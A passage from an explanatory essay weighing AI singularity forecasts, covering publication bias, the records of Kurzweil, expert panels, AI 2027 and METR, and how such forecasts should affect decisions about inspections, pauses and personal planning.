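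Failures also make the news less often than successes, which weakens the evidence considerably. Suppose that companies try AI on 100 famous problems. If it has a 1 per cent chance of solving each, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent, and if it has a 5 per cent chance, that rises to 99 per cent. A reader who hears only that AI has solved a famous problem learns little about which rate is right, because the headline is only about 1.6 times as likely at the higher rate. If she learns that it solved exactly five of the 100, the evidence favours the higher rate by about 60 to 1. Marcus sees the same bias in reports about jobs. In what he calls the Klarna effect, after the payments company, employers boast of replacing staff with AI and later quietly rehire people. He also notes that Musk promised AGI by 2025.

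The best remedy is to publish failures along with successes. Benchmarks already do this, since a failed task lowers the score. OpenAI's monthly record of its internal tasks does the same for real work. Naam used that record to argue against believers in an imminent singularity, and praises the company for releasing it.

Many of the singularity's promoters sell AI, and Marcus thinks outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job. That is a reason to discount what Altman and Musk say, but Good and Vinge had no AI models to sell, and *AI 2027*'s first author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI employee who is calling for a pause. Huang, who profits from AI as much as anyone, calls the singularity made up. Critics may have commercial ties too. Hanania considers AI a normal technology, and his post *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* was sponsored by Mechanize,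 which makes practice environments for AI. He observes that people on his side prefer to look at markets, while believers listen to people who work in the industry. A fair reader should look at both and give most weight to claims that go against the speaker's interest.

### How the forecasters have done

Kurzweil's two famous dates, 2029 and 2045, have not yet arrived, so he can be judged only on his shorter-range forecasts. By his own grading, 86 per cent of the 147 predictions he had made for 2009 were right or essentially right. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong graded his 1999 predictions for 2019 and judged more than half to be false. He has been better at predicting what computers would be able to do than how soon people would use those abilities in everyday life.

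Panels of experts have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other questions, gave it 2.3 per cent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

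*AI 2027* has the most instructive record, because its team keeps publishing numbers and grading its own predictions. The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI automating AI research in 2027. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article, the team later moved fully autonomous programming to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Kokotajlo explained that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his team's estimates had been later than 2027 even when it came out. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published a formal grading of the predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

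Then the forecast dates began to move earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them. METR's report came out less than three months later, and everyone who wrote the November post now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland's median had been around 2030. They calculate that the speed-up from AI is now five months ahead of the original scenario.

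Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, so the revisions aren't in themselves a fault. Anyone who makes many forecasts should also sometimes see an event they gave a 4 per cent chance. But a single report moved Lifland's date by about three years, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence. Their dates are therefore uncertain by years in both directions. Mowshowitz thinks they should have seen the acceleration coming months earlier, but he worries that some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below half.

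The November post supports its forecast with several calculations. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, extending the productivity gains that employees report gives mid-2028, and the full forecasting model gives February 2027 once it matches METR's estimate. Most of these calculations rest on the same few figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The straight-line calculation assumes no further acceleration, so a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 even if the pace never rose again, and its arrival alone wouldn't show that a runaway had begun.

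Other forecasts from early 2026 will soon be testable too. In February, in METR's series of informal research updates, *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR described a simpler model that put the automation of 99 per cent of AI research at about 2032. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending.

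Sceptics have a mixed record too. In May METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview alarmed many people online. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the chart covered only software, that 50 per cent success was a low bar, and that Mythos was close to the trend on Epoch's broader index. All of this was true, and Epoch's index has kept rising at much the same pace. Yet METR's November report found that Anthropic had sped up, so the people who panicked in May may have been right for the wrong reason.

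These records suggest that cautious forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests, while bolder ones have tended to overestimate how soon it would do the corresponding work. By Naam's calculation, the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of the real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold, though he grants that the scenario predicted some gap between tests and real work. When a forecast comes true, it helps to check whether it was about tests or real work.

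### What it does to people's plans

The three views are useful in different ways. The steady-progress view gives approximate dates, which a company can use to decide when to train its staff or build a data centre. The normal-technology view highlights liability, regulation and retraining, which people can start working on now. Belief in a singularity mostly adds urgency. After METR's report, for example, Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

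Whether such a warning should change a plan depends on what the plan costs. If a system of inspections costs 1 billion dollars and would prevent 10 billion dollars' worth of damage, but only if a singularity is under way, it is worth having at any probability above 10 per cent. The reader in the worked example should therefore support it at 20, 26 or 68 per cent, and the news makes no difference to her. A government considering closing its medical schools because AI will soon replace doctors would need to be nearly certain, so the news shouldn't change its decision either. News matters for decisions that require a probability between these extremes. If a pause in AI development would cost half as much as the damage it prevented, the reader should oppose it at 26 per cent and support it at 68. Arguing about METR's report is therefore worthwhile for someone deciding on a pause, but much less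 so for someone deciding on inspections.

Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, suggests that business owners find out what their systems can already do without supervision and decide what evidence would show that autonomy was growing faster than their controls. Both steps are sensible whether or not the singularity ever happens.

Vinge thought that life after a singularity would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and remarked that this almost by definition makes long-term thinking impractical in a future that contains one. But nobody knows whether our future does, so the remark is a weaker reason to neglect long-term planning than it seems. For example, a thirty-year-old woman deciding whether to save for a pension will need the money if there is no singularity. If there is one, her savings might be worthless because machines have made everything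 cheap, or worth a fortune because owners of capital receive nearly all income, as in Nordhaus's simulation. If she can't tell which is more likely, the possibility of a singularity gives her little reason to save more or less, and she should decide as if it weren't coming.

The reasoning is different when she has some idea of what would happen. If she is choosing between ten years of training for routine desk work or as a surgeon, she has good reason to think that AI will affect the desk work first. She would expect the same if AI improved steadily, so she doesn't need to believe in a singularity to take it into account.
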